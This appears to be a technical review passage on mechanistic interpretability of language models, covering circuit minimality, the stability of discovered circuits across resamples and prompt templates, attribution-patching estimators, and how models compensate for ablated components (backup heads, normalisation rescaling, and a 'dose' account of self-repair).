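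Their work also exposes a weakness in testing edges one at a time. Consider a model that combines its components by XOR and should output x₂. A proposed circuit has three components:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = x₁, v₃ = x₁

The circuit correctly outputs x₂ because v₂ and v₃ cancel. Removing any one of its three components makes the output wrong, but removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which is correct by itself. Testing the components one at a time therefore makes all three look necessary. Hadad and colleagues call this circuit *locally minimal*. They call a circuit *subset-minimal* if no group of its components can be removed without making it unfaithful, and *cardinally minimal* if the model contains no smaller faithful circuit.

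They prove that a simple search that removes one component at a time reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. The indirect-object circuit may not meet this condition under ordinary scores, since Shi and colleagues found that removing edges sometimes made it more faithful. Verifiers are still too slow for large models, so nobody has certified a language-model circuit in this way.

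Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, provide a guarantee that does extend to GPT-2 small, but it concerns the search rather than the circuit's faithfulness. They delete each example from the discovery set with probability p, run the search on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep a component only if they can be confident that the search would include it in more than a share τ of such runs. With 99.9% confidence, the decision to keep it would then survive any r additions, deletions or substitutions in the original set, where

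r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p, rounded down

With τ = 0.95, deleting 60% of the examples gives r = 1, and deleting 99% gives r = 59. Protecting against more changes therefore requires a search that works on much less data.

In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits matched the ordinary search's best accuracy with 58% fewer edges on the indirect-object task and 75% fewer on the greater-than task. Anani and colleagues tuned p and τ for each task and reported the best setting, so these reductions may be somewhat optimistic. The method also certifies an irrelevant edge if the search includes it on nearly every subset of the data, so the guarantee can't correct a consistent error.

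## Whether the same circuit is found again on new data

The certificates of Anani and colleagues guarantee that a circuit stays the same under small changes to the prompts used in the search. Most circuits have no such guarantee, and the error bar on a circuit's score doesn't provide one, because it is calculated for a single fixed set of edges. Suppose a search on 500 prompts returns a circuit with a faithfulness of 90 ± 1%, and the same search on 500 new prompts returns another circuit, also at 90 ± 1%. Both error bars could be correct even if the two circuits had no edges in common. Researchers who interpreted the edges would then explain the mechanism differently each time.

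### Circuit discovery as estimation

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the search for a circuit as a statistical estimate with three steps:

1. For each prompt x and its corrupted partner x′, measure the effect of every edge e. This effect, S(e, x, x′), is the change in the model's score when e carries its activation from x′ instead of x.
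2. Average each edge's effects over the prompts in the discovery set.
3. Keep the edges with the largest averages, down to some cut-off.

The average estimates E[S(e, x, x′)], the edge's mean effect over all prompts of this kind, so it would differ slightly on a new sample of prompts.

Because of the cut-off, these slight differences can produce different circuits. Suppose the circuit has room for one more edge, and the two candidates have true mean effects of 0.11 and 0.10. If both effects have a standard deviation of 0.05 across prompts and vary independently, a search on 100 prompts will pick the weaker edge about 8% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.10, this rises to about 24%. A large circuit may have many edges this closely matched near its cut-off.

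Measuring the effects exactly takes a separate run for every edge on every prompt, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Many searches therefore use *edge attribution patching* (EAP), which estimates all the effects on a prompt from two forward passes and one backward pass:

S ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂F/∂a

In this formula, a and a′ are the edge's activations on the clean and corrupted prompts, and F is the score. The formula assumes that the score changes linearly with the activation. If F = a² and the activation goes from 3 to 0, the true change is −9, but the gradient at 3 is 6, so the estimate is −18. The integrated-gradients version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient at several points between the clean and corrupted prompts. The gradients at 3, 2, 1 and 0 are 6, 4, 2 and 0, which average 3, so the estimate is −9, which is correct.

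### Overlap between repeated searches

To compare two circuits, researchers usually calculate the *Jaccard index* of their edges, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

J = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|

Two circuits of ten edges that share six have 14 different edges between them, so their Jaccard index is 6/14, or 0.43. For circuits of equal size, an index of 0.8 means that they share 89% of their edges, and an index of 0.56 means that they share 72%. The index expected by chance rises with circuit size. It is about 0.03 for two random sets that each contain 5% of a model's edges, and about 0.18 for two that each contain 30%.

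Researchers can estimate the stability of a search without collecting new data by bootstrapping the entire search. They resample the prompts many times and find the circuit from scratch on each resample. A resample of the same size as the original set contains about 63% of the original prompts, some more than once. The average Jaccard index over all pairs of circuits shows how much the result depends on the particular prompts.

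Méloux and colleagues first measured the effects of single edges in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object and year-comparison tasks. The standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation added noise of its own. The averages can still be reliable despite this variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 1,000 independent prompts has a standard error of only about 3% of the mean. The variation matters most near the cut-off for including an edge in the circuit, where edges have similar averages.

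They then ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap resamples for each of several combinations of model and task. The table gives the mean Jaccard index, followed by the circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's.

| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.67 (11%) | 0.39 (66%) | 0.34 (69%) |
| Subject-verb agreement | 1.00 (8%) | 0.66 (80%) | 0.69 (75%) |
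| Year comparison | No figure | 0.42 (21%) | 0.33 (21%) |

The average index was 0.561, or 0.50 without the one perfect score, which comes from a circuit with just one edge. Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Only the one-edge circuit meets this standard. They describe the threshold as tentative and leave it to the field to agree on a better one.

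A fixed threshold is harder to meet for small circuits. With the usual settings, the indirect-object circuit in Llama-3.2-1B has only seven edges, so replacing one lowers the index to 6/8, or 0.75. That circuit also gives a different answer from the model on about two-thirds of the prompts, so its instability is weak evidence about circuits that do reproduce the behaviour. The indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small are better evidence because they match the model's answer on 89% of prompts. Their overlap is still only 0.67.

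The size of the bootstrap effect is also uncertain. When Méloux and colleagues generated new datasets instead of resampling, the average index rose to 0.790, and the circuit error for the indirect-object task in Llama-3.2-1B fell from 66% to 15%. A new dataset should bring about as much sampling noise as a bootstrap resample of the same size, so the two experiments probably differed in something besides the resampling, such as the number or kind of prompts.

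Changing the search settings can change the circuit even when the prompts stay the same. On the year-comparison task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one version of EAP-IG returned 10 edges and another returned 28, with circuit errors of 20% and 19%. The two circuits shared only three edges. The versions combined scores differently and used different replacement values, so they didn't measure exactly the same thing, but the circuit errors give no reason to prefer either circuit.

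Some edges recur much more often than others. Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits for year comparison in GPT-2 small while varying the search in many ways. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and about half of those appeared in fewer than a tenth of the circuits. But the edge from the eleventh MLP layer to the logits appeared in 91.5%. Reporting how often each edge recurs is therefore more useful than reporting a single index, which gives the loss of a central edge the same weight as the loss of a marginal one.

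### Better scores and different wordings

If part of the instability comes from the approximation, a more exact approximation should reduce it. Wu and colleagues tested this with a scoring rule based on conductance, which they call CEAP. EAP-IG gives every gradient along the path equal weight, even if the edge's activation hardly moves for most of the way. CEAP weights each gradient by how far the activation moves during that step:

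S ≈ Σ (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ) × ∂F/∂aₖ

Suppose an activation rises by 2, all in the second half of the path. The gradient is 5 in the first half and 1 in the second, because other activations are changing too. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise by the average gradient and gets 2 × 3 = 6. CEAP multiplies the rise in each half by that half's gradient and gets 0 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 2, which is the change that actually passed through this activation. Wu and colleagues prove that when the score is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always ranks the branches by the size of their true effects, whereas EAP-IG can rank them wrongly.

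A comparison of CEAP with EAP-IG used four sets of 1,000 prompts, drawn from about 10,000, for three tasks in four models, with the sentence templates kept separate. Each method was used to find a circuit on each set, and the circuits from different sets were then compared. CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another more than EAP-IG's did, or about as much. The circuits from the two methods were about equally faithful, so CEAP did not become more stable by including irrelevant edges. Because both methods used the same data, the improvement must come from the scoring, which means that some of the instability under EAP-IG is noise in the estimator.

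Circuits still differed between templates when the scoring was improved. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. Template also affected the circuits for the indirect-object and year-comparison tasks, and the results were similar in Pythia-160M. Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase the task in endless ways.

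The agreement templates may differ in what they require of the model. In "The teacher from the cities", an attention head has to carry the information that "teacher" is singular to the last position, where the model predicts the verb. In "The books that the teacher", the noun that determines the verb is already at the last position. Both prompts test subject-verb agreement, but a model could plausibly use different edges for them.

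This doesn't necessarily conflict with the average overlap of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found when they paraphrased their prompts. They didn't paraphrase the agreement prompts, and they averaged the effects over each dataset before choosing edges. Averaging hides differences between single prompts, as it does with faithfulness.

Overlap between circuits found on different templates also needs a control, such as the overlap between circuits for different tasks. Wu and colleagues tested models trained to have few non-zero weights, to see whether this made them use one circuit for all templates. Overlap between templates rose, but so did overlap between circuits for different tasks, so the rise could mean that unrelated computations had come to share components.

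### Testing circuits on each other's prompts

Two circuits with different edges may still do the same work, and the way to find out is to run each on the other's prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, did this for 32 variants of four tasks. The indirect-object variants included passive sentences, sentences with three people, and sentences about "Person X" and "Person Y". For each variant, Rai and colleagues ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts and kept 5% of the model's edges. They then measured

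shortfall = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ)

Here Dⱼ is a set of 200 test prompts from variant j, Cⱼ is the circuit found on that variant, Cᵢ is the circuit found on another variant, and f is faithfulness.

A small shortfall could be chance, so a transfer counts as a failure only if the shortfall exceeds both variants' *noise floors*. A variant's noise floor measures how much the faithfulness of its own circuit differs between two resamples of its test prompts. The floor is the 95th percentile of 2,000 such differences, and the median floor across variants was 5.6 percentage points.

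| Result for a pair of variants | Number of pairs | Median Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Each circuit works on the other's prompts | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one circuit works on the other's prompts | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither circuit works on the other's prompts | 7 | 0.45 |

The circuit pairs in the top two rows overlap by almost the same amount, so the Jaccard index is a poor guide to whether one circuit can replace another. For comparison, circuits found on two separate halves of the same variant's prompts had an index of 0.580.

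Rai and colleagues treat the seven pairs in the last row as their strongest evidence for separate mechanisms. One pair compares names with letters in GPT-2 small. The circuit found on names scored 56% on letters, compared with 83% for the circuit found on letters. The letter circuit scored 60% on names, compared with 73% for the name circuit. Both gaps, 27 and 13 points, were well above the noise floor of 4 points.

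When a circuit found on one dataset works on a second, but the second dataset's circuit fails on the first, one mechanism may include the other or the two may partly overlap. This one-way transfer can also mean that one search found a better circuit. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on passive sentences scored only 52% on those sentences, while a circuit found on active sentences with the subject first ("John and Mary … John") scored 85% on them. The search on passive sentences must have missed edges that were useful there, so the fact that its circuit failed on active sentences is weak evidence for a second mechanism.

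The noise floor can't rule out that the search itself produced the shortfall, because it measures only the variation between test prompts, with the circuit fixed. A circuit found on another 600 prompts of the same variant might also fall short by more than 5.6 points. To estimate how large a shortfall the search can produce by itself, researchers could find circuits on two halves of one variant, test both on the same held-out prompts, and measure the typical difference between their results.

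A stable, faithful circuit may also combine several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for a circuit using an equal mixture of indirect-object prompts and repeated sequences.

| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on indirect objects | Faithfulness on sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects only | 63% | 24% |
| Sequences only | −47% | 60% |
| Equal mixture | 63% | 63% |

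Almost all the edges in the mixed circuit came from the other two circuits: 39% only from the indirect-object circuit, 32% only from the sequence circuit, and 27% from both. Bootstrapping would probably not reveal the mixture, because each resample would contain both tasks in roughly equal shares, so the search could return the same combined circuit every time.

### Different edges, same function

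*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied how common the words in the prompt were. Each prompt contained five words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again. The model had to copy the target. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands and from a mixture of all four. They searched for the circuit three times under each of these five conditions, with new words each time, in five Pythia models.

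| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three searches for a band. Yet across the five models, a circuit's average accuracy on prompts from another search in the same band was 99.0–101.7% of its accuracy on prompts from its own search.

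The overlap was slightly but reliably higher within bands than between them, so some edges might specialise in rare or common words. To test this, the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the band they came from and by 73.3 points on the others, while the same number of random edges raised it by 1 point. The added edges were therefore useful for words of any frequency.

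A test that never detects separate mechanisms would give the same result, so the researchers checked their tests on small transformers trained to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different groups of components for the two rules, and the circuit searches and transfer tests detected a difference in those models. In the Pythia models, the tests could still have missed advantages of about 1 to 3 percentage points. They also couldn't detect specialisation at particular token positions or within a component.

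The result depends on ablating individual edges rather than whole components. In Pythia-1.4B, leaving every outgoing edge of the selected components intact raised the accuracy of the shared edges by 85 percentage points. With those edges intact, two incomplete circuits could both appear to transfer well.

These findings are compatible with those of Wu and colleagues and Rai and colleagues, because the experiments changed different things. Replacing common words with rare ones leaves sentence structure alone, whereas a new template can change where the relevant information is and what the model has to do with it. A smaller experiment in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* supports this reading. It used subject-verb agreement, the task on which Wu and colleagues found almost no overlap between groups of templates, but kept one sentence pattern and varied only how common the subject was. The circuits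 again differed in their edges but mostly worked on each other's prompts.

The disagreement is about what a difference in edges proves. Wu and colleagues infer from the low overlap between templates that models use redundant algorithms. The Pythia results show that low overlap doesn't justify this inference without a transfer test, although an overlap near zero is far lower than any in those results. Wu and colleagues do report one functional failure. When they patched in a circuit from one prompt to encourage plural verbs on another, the model favoured singular verbs instead. This single case shows that such failures can happen, but not how common they are.

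### What an unstable circuit can mean

There are at least three explanations for a search that returns different circuits, and they predict different results in further experiments.

| Explanation | More prompts and exact effects | Running circuits on other templates | Using another search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimator is noisy | Overlap rises | Circuits vary in quality, regardless of template | Methods agree more as they become more exact |
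| Several circuits reproduce the behaviour | Overlap may also rise | Every good circuit works on all templates | Methods return different circuits that work equally well |
| The task is really several tasks | Overlap rises within templates but stays low between some of them | Circuits work on some templates and fail on others | Methods divide the templates in the same way |

More data can't distinguish noise from several coexisting circuits. If the two edges with effects of 0.11 and 0.10 belong to separate routes, either of which can produce the behaviour, a search on 100 prompts sometimes selects the weaker route. With 10,000 prompts, it almost always selects the stronger one, and the Jaccard index approaches 1, even though the other route still works. High overlap shows that the search is consistent, but researchers need a different search method to test whether the circuit is unique. Méloux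 and colleagues likewise caution that instability is compatible with several valid circuits but doesn't prove that they exist.

Combining several searches should help if the estimator is noisy. In the Pythia experiments, keeping only the edges that appeared in most of the repeated searches raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. This suggests that a single search had picked up some of the discarded edges by chance.

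To test whether a task is several tasks, researchers can group the prompts before searching for circuits. Rai and colleagues clustered prompts by which edges mattered on each one, without telling the algorithm which variant a prompt came from. For the seven pairs of variants in which neither circuit transferred to the other variant, the clusters largely separated the two variants. In four of the seven, different clusters also produced circuits that worked on different variants. But random groups of prompts showed a similar division in two of the seven, and for the other pairs of variants the clusters were not consistently better than random groups. Dividing the data can therefore create apparent differences between circuits, so researchers who group prompts need random groups as a control.

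One experiment could test all three explanations. Researchers would run two search methods on several separate samples from each template, then test every circuit on held-out prompts from every template by ablating individual edges. Differences between circuits found on samples from the same template would measure the noise of each search method. If the two methods consistently found different circuits that worked equally well, the circuit would not be unique. If circuits failed on other templates by more than search noise could explain, the templates would represent several tasks rather than one. The compute required depends on the search method. The searches for the 75 Pythia circuits took about 736 GPU-hours in total, but gradient-based methods need far fewer runs.

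## Backup and compensation: when a small effect hides a large role

When several routes can produce the same behaviour, ablating one may change very little, even if the model normally relies on it. In 2022, Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any copies. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

Wang and colleagues then measured every head's direct influence on the output again, with the name movers still ablated. Several heads that had helped slightly before were now the main contributors. The two negative name movers had weakened, one of them so much that it now pushed the output towards the right name. Eight heads had an effect above 2% and didn't already belong to another class, so they named these backup name movers. Four of them attend to names much as the name movers do, two attend to both names equally, and the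 other two attend mainly to the subject ("John").

### Overdetermination and preemption

An ablation experiment applies a counterfactual test of causation, in which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses a standard example from philosophy to explain why this test misses some causes. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock could break it. If both rocks hit at the same time, the breakage is *overdetermined*. If Suzy's rock hits first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, Suzy's throw *preempts* Billy's. In both cases the bottle still breaks if we remove either rock, so by this test neither throw was a cause.

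A saturating neuron could produce overdetermination in a network. Suppose a neuron's activation can't exceed 1, and either of two heads can bring it to 1 alone. Ablating one head then leaves the neuron at 1, and only ablating both brings it down to 0. Mueller knew of no confirmed case in a large language model, where contributions usually add up, so removing one has at least some effect. The OR gates that Chen and colleagues have since reported in GPT-2 small fit this description.

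The backup name movers are a case of preemption, because they could copy the name but the name movers do it first. Mueller writes that ablating components one at a time would reveal the preempting cause and miss only the backup. But if the backup compensates fully, ablating the preempting cause doesn't change the outcome, and the experimenter misses both. Wang and colleagues found the name movers because they froze the other heads, which kept them from taking over.

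### Direct effect and self-repair

The final residual stream is the sum of all the components' outputs. Before the model turns this vector into logits, layer normalisation divides it by a scale factor S, which is proportional to the vector's length. If S stays fixed, the correct token's logit is a sum with one term for each component, and a component's term is its *direct effect*. Its *total effect* is the change in the logit when the experimenter ablates the component and lets everything after it respond.

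Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit, and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and the replacement value contributes almost nothing, so ΔDE is −0.5. If the logit falls by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and the rest of the model has made up 60% of the loss. If the logit falls by 0.7, self-repair is −0.2, which means later components work worse without the head.

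This definition covers only what a head writes directly to the output. The duplicate-token heads work at an earlier position in the sentence, so they have no direct effect on the final prediction. If another head took over their function, the formula could not separate that compensation from the damage that ablating them does to later heads.

### How much models repair

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with outputs from 15 other prompts, and compared every layer's direct effect on the model's preferred token before and after the replacement. In their examples, ablating one attention layer made attention layer 20 contribute more, while the other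 attention layers hardly changed.

In the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit to each prompt's direct effect explained 92% of its variance, though this does not mean that it repaired 92% of the loss. In every layer after the thirteenth, the fitted slope was below one, so a typical ablation still lowered the logit overall.

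Compensation doesn't require dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to cope without them. Wang and colleagues had guessed that backups come from dropout, but the Chinchilla model compensated even though it was trained without it. Dropout may still have contributed in GPT-2.

Rushing and Nanda looked for repair on ordinary text after ablating single heads by resampling their outputs. For each head, they concentrated on the 2% of tokens where it had its largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed repair, but on average it was incomplete. Across tokens, it ranged from almost none to more than the original direct effect, so ablating a helpful head sometimes improved the prediction. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the direct effect was not clearly related to the change in the logit.

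Rushing and Nanda find it somewhat reassuring for circuit searches that the repair is only partial. A search only has to decide whether a component matters, and the most important components matter so much more than the rest that they are usually easy to identify even after repair. However, a search may drop a component near the cut-off merely because the model compensates well for its removal.

### How normalisation repairs a loss

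Part of the repair needs no other component to change what it does. It happens in four steps:

1. The head's output points roughly the same way as the rest of the residual stream, because several components favour the same token.
2. Ablating the head therefore shortens the stream, and the scale factor falls from S to S′.
3. The model now divides by a smaller number, so every remaining contribution to the logits grows by the factor S/S′.
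4. This growth offsets some of the loss.

For a head with nothing after it except normalisation, Rushing and Nanda derive

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the correct token's logit is 12 and the head's direct effect is 0.5.

| S/S′ | Growth of the existing logit | Loss of the head | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | −0.500 | −0.500 |
| 1.02 | +0.240 | −0.510 | −0.270 |
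| 1.05 | +0.600 | −0.525 | +0.075 |

A 2% change in scale reverses almost half of the drop in the logit, and a 5% change raises the logit above its original value. Rushing and Nanda saw such rises when they zero-ablated a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M. That model runs its attention and MLP layers in parallel, so only normalisation follows the last layer's heads and could have caused the rise. For another head in the same layer, the scale factor fell on 91% of the selected tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero ablation often shrinks the residual stream most, probably because a mean or resampled activation restores some of the length that the head usually adds.

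A higher logit doesn't necessarily mean a better prediction, because normalisation also scales up every other token's logit. Rescaling affects the logit difference less. The intact model's logit difference on the indirect-object task is 3.56, so a 2% change in scale changes it by only 0.07, and rescaling alone cannot reverse which name the model prefers.

Across many layers, normalisation offset about 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda consider this figure rough, because they had to limit each token's share to between 0 and 100% to keep extreme ratios from dominating the average. They sometimes describe it as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. In the example with a direct effect of 0.5 and a repair of 0.3, 30% of the direct effect is 0.15, which is half of the repair.

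### Backup and released opposition

A later component can also offset the loss of an earlier one, either by taking over its function or by no longer counteracting its effect. McGrath and colleagues separate the two with a toy model whose output is the sum of an early and a later component.

| Type | Early component, intact | Later component, intact | Output, intact | Later component after ablating the early one | Output after ablation |
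|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 5 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In both rows the total effect is zero and the later component's contribution rises by 5, so an experimenter who looks only at these changes can't tell a backup from an erasing component. The two cases differ in the intact model, where the erasing component cancels the early component's contribution and the backup does nothing.

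Real models show both. In the Chinchilla model, late MLP layers tended to lower the score of the token that the attention layers favoured, but lowered it less once an attention layer was ablated. By layer 23, where compensation was most regular, nearly all of it came from these MLP layers rather than from other attention layers. Rushing and Nanda traced this kind of reduced suppression to small sets of neurons. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved change with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of tokens.

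In the indirect-object circuit, the two kinds work side by side. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), the negative name movers attend to a name that earlier heads have already boosted, and lower its score. The backup name movers attend *less* to a name that earlier heads have boosted, and raise the score of whatever name they attend to. Ablating the name movers therefore helps "Mary" twice, through less suppression and more copying. To divide the credit, the paper computes each component's share of the repair as

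(y − x) / Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ)

where x and y are the component's contributions to the logit difference before and after the ablation, and the sum runs over all later components. If a negative head goes from −1.0 to −0.2 and a backup head from 0.1 to 0.5, the negative head gets two-thirds of the credit, even though it still works against the right name.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that models contain backup heads because each layer refines a provisional answer held in the residual stream. On this account, several heads can copy names. The earliest one does so and writes a signal that the name has been copied, and the later heads then don't copy it. When Rushing and Nanda fed the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to copy names. However, they had the impression that models don't compensate for the loss of previous-token and induction heads, so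 this explanation can't cover every case.

### Ablation as a dose

In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues argued that self-repair does have a single explanation. They proposed that later components already oppose the ablated component before the ablation, and that ablating it removes this opposition.

The test used four instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, which judged statements true or false. Each true statement had a false twin that differed only in the fact asserted. The score was the verdict margin, the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's. In each model, giving one or two "core" neurons the activations they had on the statement's twin lowered the margin by 53–57%.

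Instead of simply deleting the core's activation, Ahmad and colleagues set it to a chosen dose λ:

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the statement and on its twin, and Δ is the twin's activation minus the statement's. Solving for λ gives the dose of any replacement value v as 2(m − v)/Δ. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false twin, and averages 4.4 over the whole dataset.

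| What the experimenter writes in | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron's own activation | 6 | +1 |
| Dataset mean | 4.4 | +0.2 |
| Midpoint | 4 | 0 |
| The twin's activation | 2 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 |

A dose of 0 removes the difference between true and false. Zero ablation pushes the neuron well past its value for a false statement. Resampling from similar statements gives a dose near +1 or −1, depending on whether the other statement is true. The dose of a mean ablation depends on the pair. If the neuron's activations were 4.1 for the true statement and 3.9 for the false one, the same mean of 4.4 would be a dose of +4. In the real data, mean ablation gave doses as large as 5.1.

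To measure what a later neuron contributes at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues nest a second intervention inside the first:

1. Run the statement with the core at dose λ and record the margin.
2. Run the twin with the core at the mirror-image value, equally far from the midpoint on the other side, and record the later neuron's activation.
3. Run the statement again with the core at dose λ, but write in the activation from step 2, and record the margin.
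4. Subtract the margin in step 3 from the margin in step 1.

The result, E, is positive if the later neuron supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. The damage from changing the core is present in both margins, so it cancels. Between doses of −1 and +1, E followed a nearly straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant *own* is the neuron's contribution when the core carries no signal, and the slope γ is its response to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay. Their fitted values for two counterweights in Mistral give these contributions:

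| Neuron | own | γ | E in the intact model (λ = 1) | E with the signal removed (λ = 0) | E with the signal reversed (λ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 31, neuron 8773 | −0.393 | −0.398 | −0.791 | −0.393 | 0.005 |
| Layer 24, neuron 4907 | 0.095 | −0.093 | 0.002 | 0.095 | 0.188 |

The neuron in layer 31 behaves as the account claims. Removing the core's signal halves the neuron's opposition to the verdict. This raises its contribution by 0.4, which looks like new support, but the neuron still opposes the verdict.

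Before running any doses, Ahmad and colleagues chose the components to test by searching the weights for ones that promote or suppress words like "true" and "false". Most were neurons, and the rest were directions in the outputs of heads and MLP layers. Of the 81 components that come after the core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Of the other 13, seven had flat responses and six narrowly missed significance.

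Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 explained 65–91% of the variance at the new doses of +½ and −½, depending on the model, with a typical error of about 9% of a component's range. This is good evidence that the response isn't a switch that stays off until the core's signal drops below some level. It doesn't establish that the response is exactly linear, because the new doses lie between the old ones, and both a curve and simple interpolation between neighbouring points predicted the results better. Beyond a dose of −1, a range that zero ablation often reaches, the response flattens and the linear law fails.

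### The dose account on the indirect-object circuit

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test in GPT-2 small, using two of the three name movers as the core. They used 300 pairs of sentences in which the names swap places. Ten of the heads they examined come late enough in the model to respond.

| Type of head | Heads within reach | Heads that follow the law | Slopes of those heads |
|---|---|---|---|
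| Negative name movers | 2 | 1 | −0.886 |
| The third name mover | 1 | 1 | −0.055 |
| Backup name movers | 7 | 5 | −0.127 to −0.018 |

All seven heads that follow the law are counterweights, and one negative name mover dominates. The other negative name mover had a curved response, which became nearly straight when Ahmad and colleagues fixed the dominant one along with the core, so it had apparently been responding to the core mostly through that head. Two backup heads hardly responded. Twelve heads that the intervention shouldn't affect served as a check. None had a reliable slope, though one gained a slope when the fit left out the intact model.

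The test covers seven "backup" heads, six of which are among the eight that Wang and colleagues listed. The other two of those eight are in the same layer as the core, so the intervention can't affect them.

### One mechanism or several?

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation". The dose account can explain some of the noise behind that conclusion. If each ablation delivers a different dose on each prompt, a later component will seem erratic even if it responds to the dose in a perfectly regular way. Nobody has yet checked whether this explains the variation they measured on ordinary text.

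The two papers seem to disagree about normalisation because they measure different things. Ahmad and colleagues examined one strong counterweight in each of three models and found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in its contribution. Normalisation also can't explain why some counterweights switch from opposing the verdict to supporting it, since rescaling never changes a sign. But the team swapped in activations from the other class, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream. They accept that deleting a component does shorten it, and say that their audit doesn't apply to deletion. The rough figure of 30% therefore still holds for ordinary ablations, and normalisation remains a separate mechanism.

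The word "counterweight" also covers components that don't oppose the behaviour. The Mistral neuron in layer 24 contributes almost nothing in the intact model and begins to help as the core's signal fades. Most people would call it a backup, but it counts as a counterweight because its slope is negative. So does the third name mover, although Wang and colleagues found it to be among the heads that most directly favour the right name. They also found that the heads that took over had already helped slightly before the name movers were removed. A negative slope shows that a component does more for the behaviour as the core does less. E in the intact model shows whether the component opposed the behaviour to begin with.

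Newer evidence also points to more than one route for compensation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. These heads fetch information from earlier in the text. Suppression by later heads faded towards zero and the backup heads' contribution grew, which fits a graded release. The paper then cut only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads. Suppression still weakened, but the backup heads hardly responded, so in this model they must react to the loss by some less direct path.

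The dose account is convincing for the dominant negative name mover and for many of the neurons in the true-or-false task. But the evidence comes mainly from that one task, where the verdict is a single token, and from components chosen because their weights were easy to read. Ahmad and colleagues also say their results don't rule out that some components respond only under ablation. This evidence is far from enough to support the claim of a single explanation.

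### What an experimenter can do

The cheapest precaution is to report the direct effect next to the total effect.

| Direct effect | Total effect | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The component writes to the output, and the model doesn't make up for its loss |
| Large | Small | The model compensates |
| Small | Large | The component works through later components, or the ablation does general damage |
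| Small | Small | The component is unimportant, is a backup, or supplies a signal that another component duplicates |

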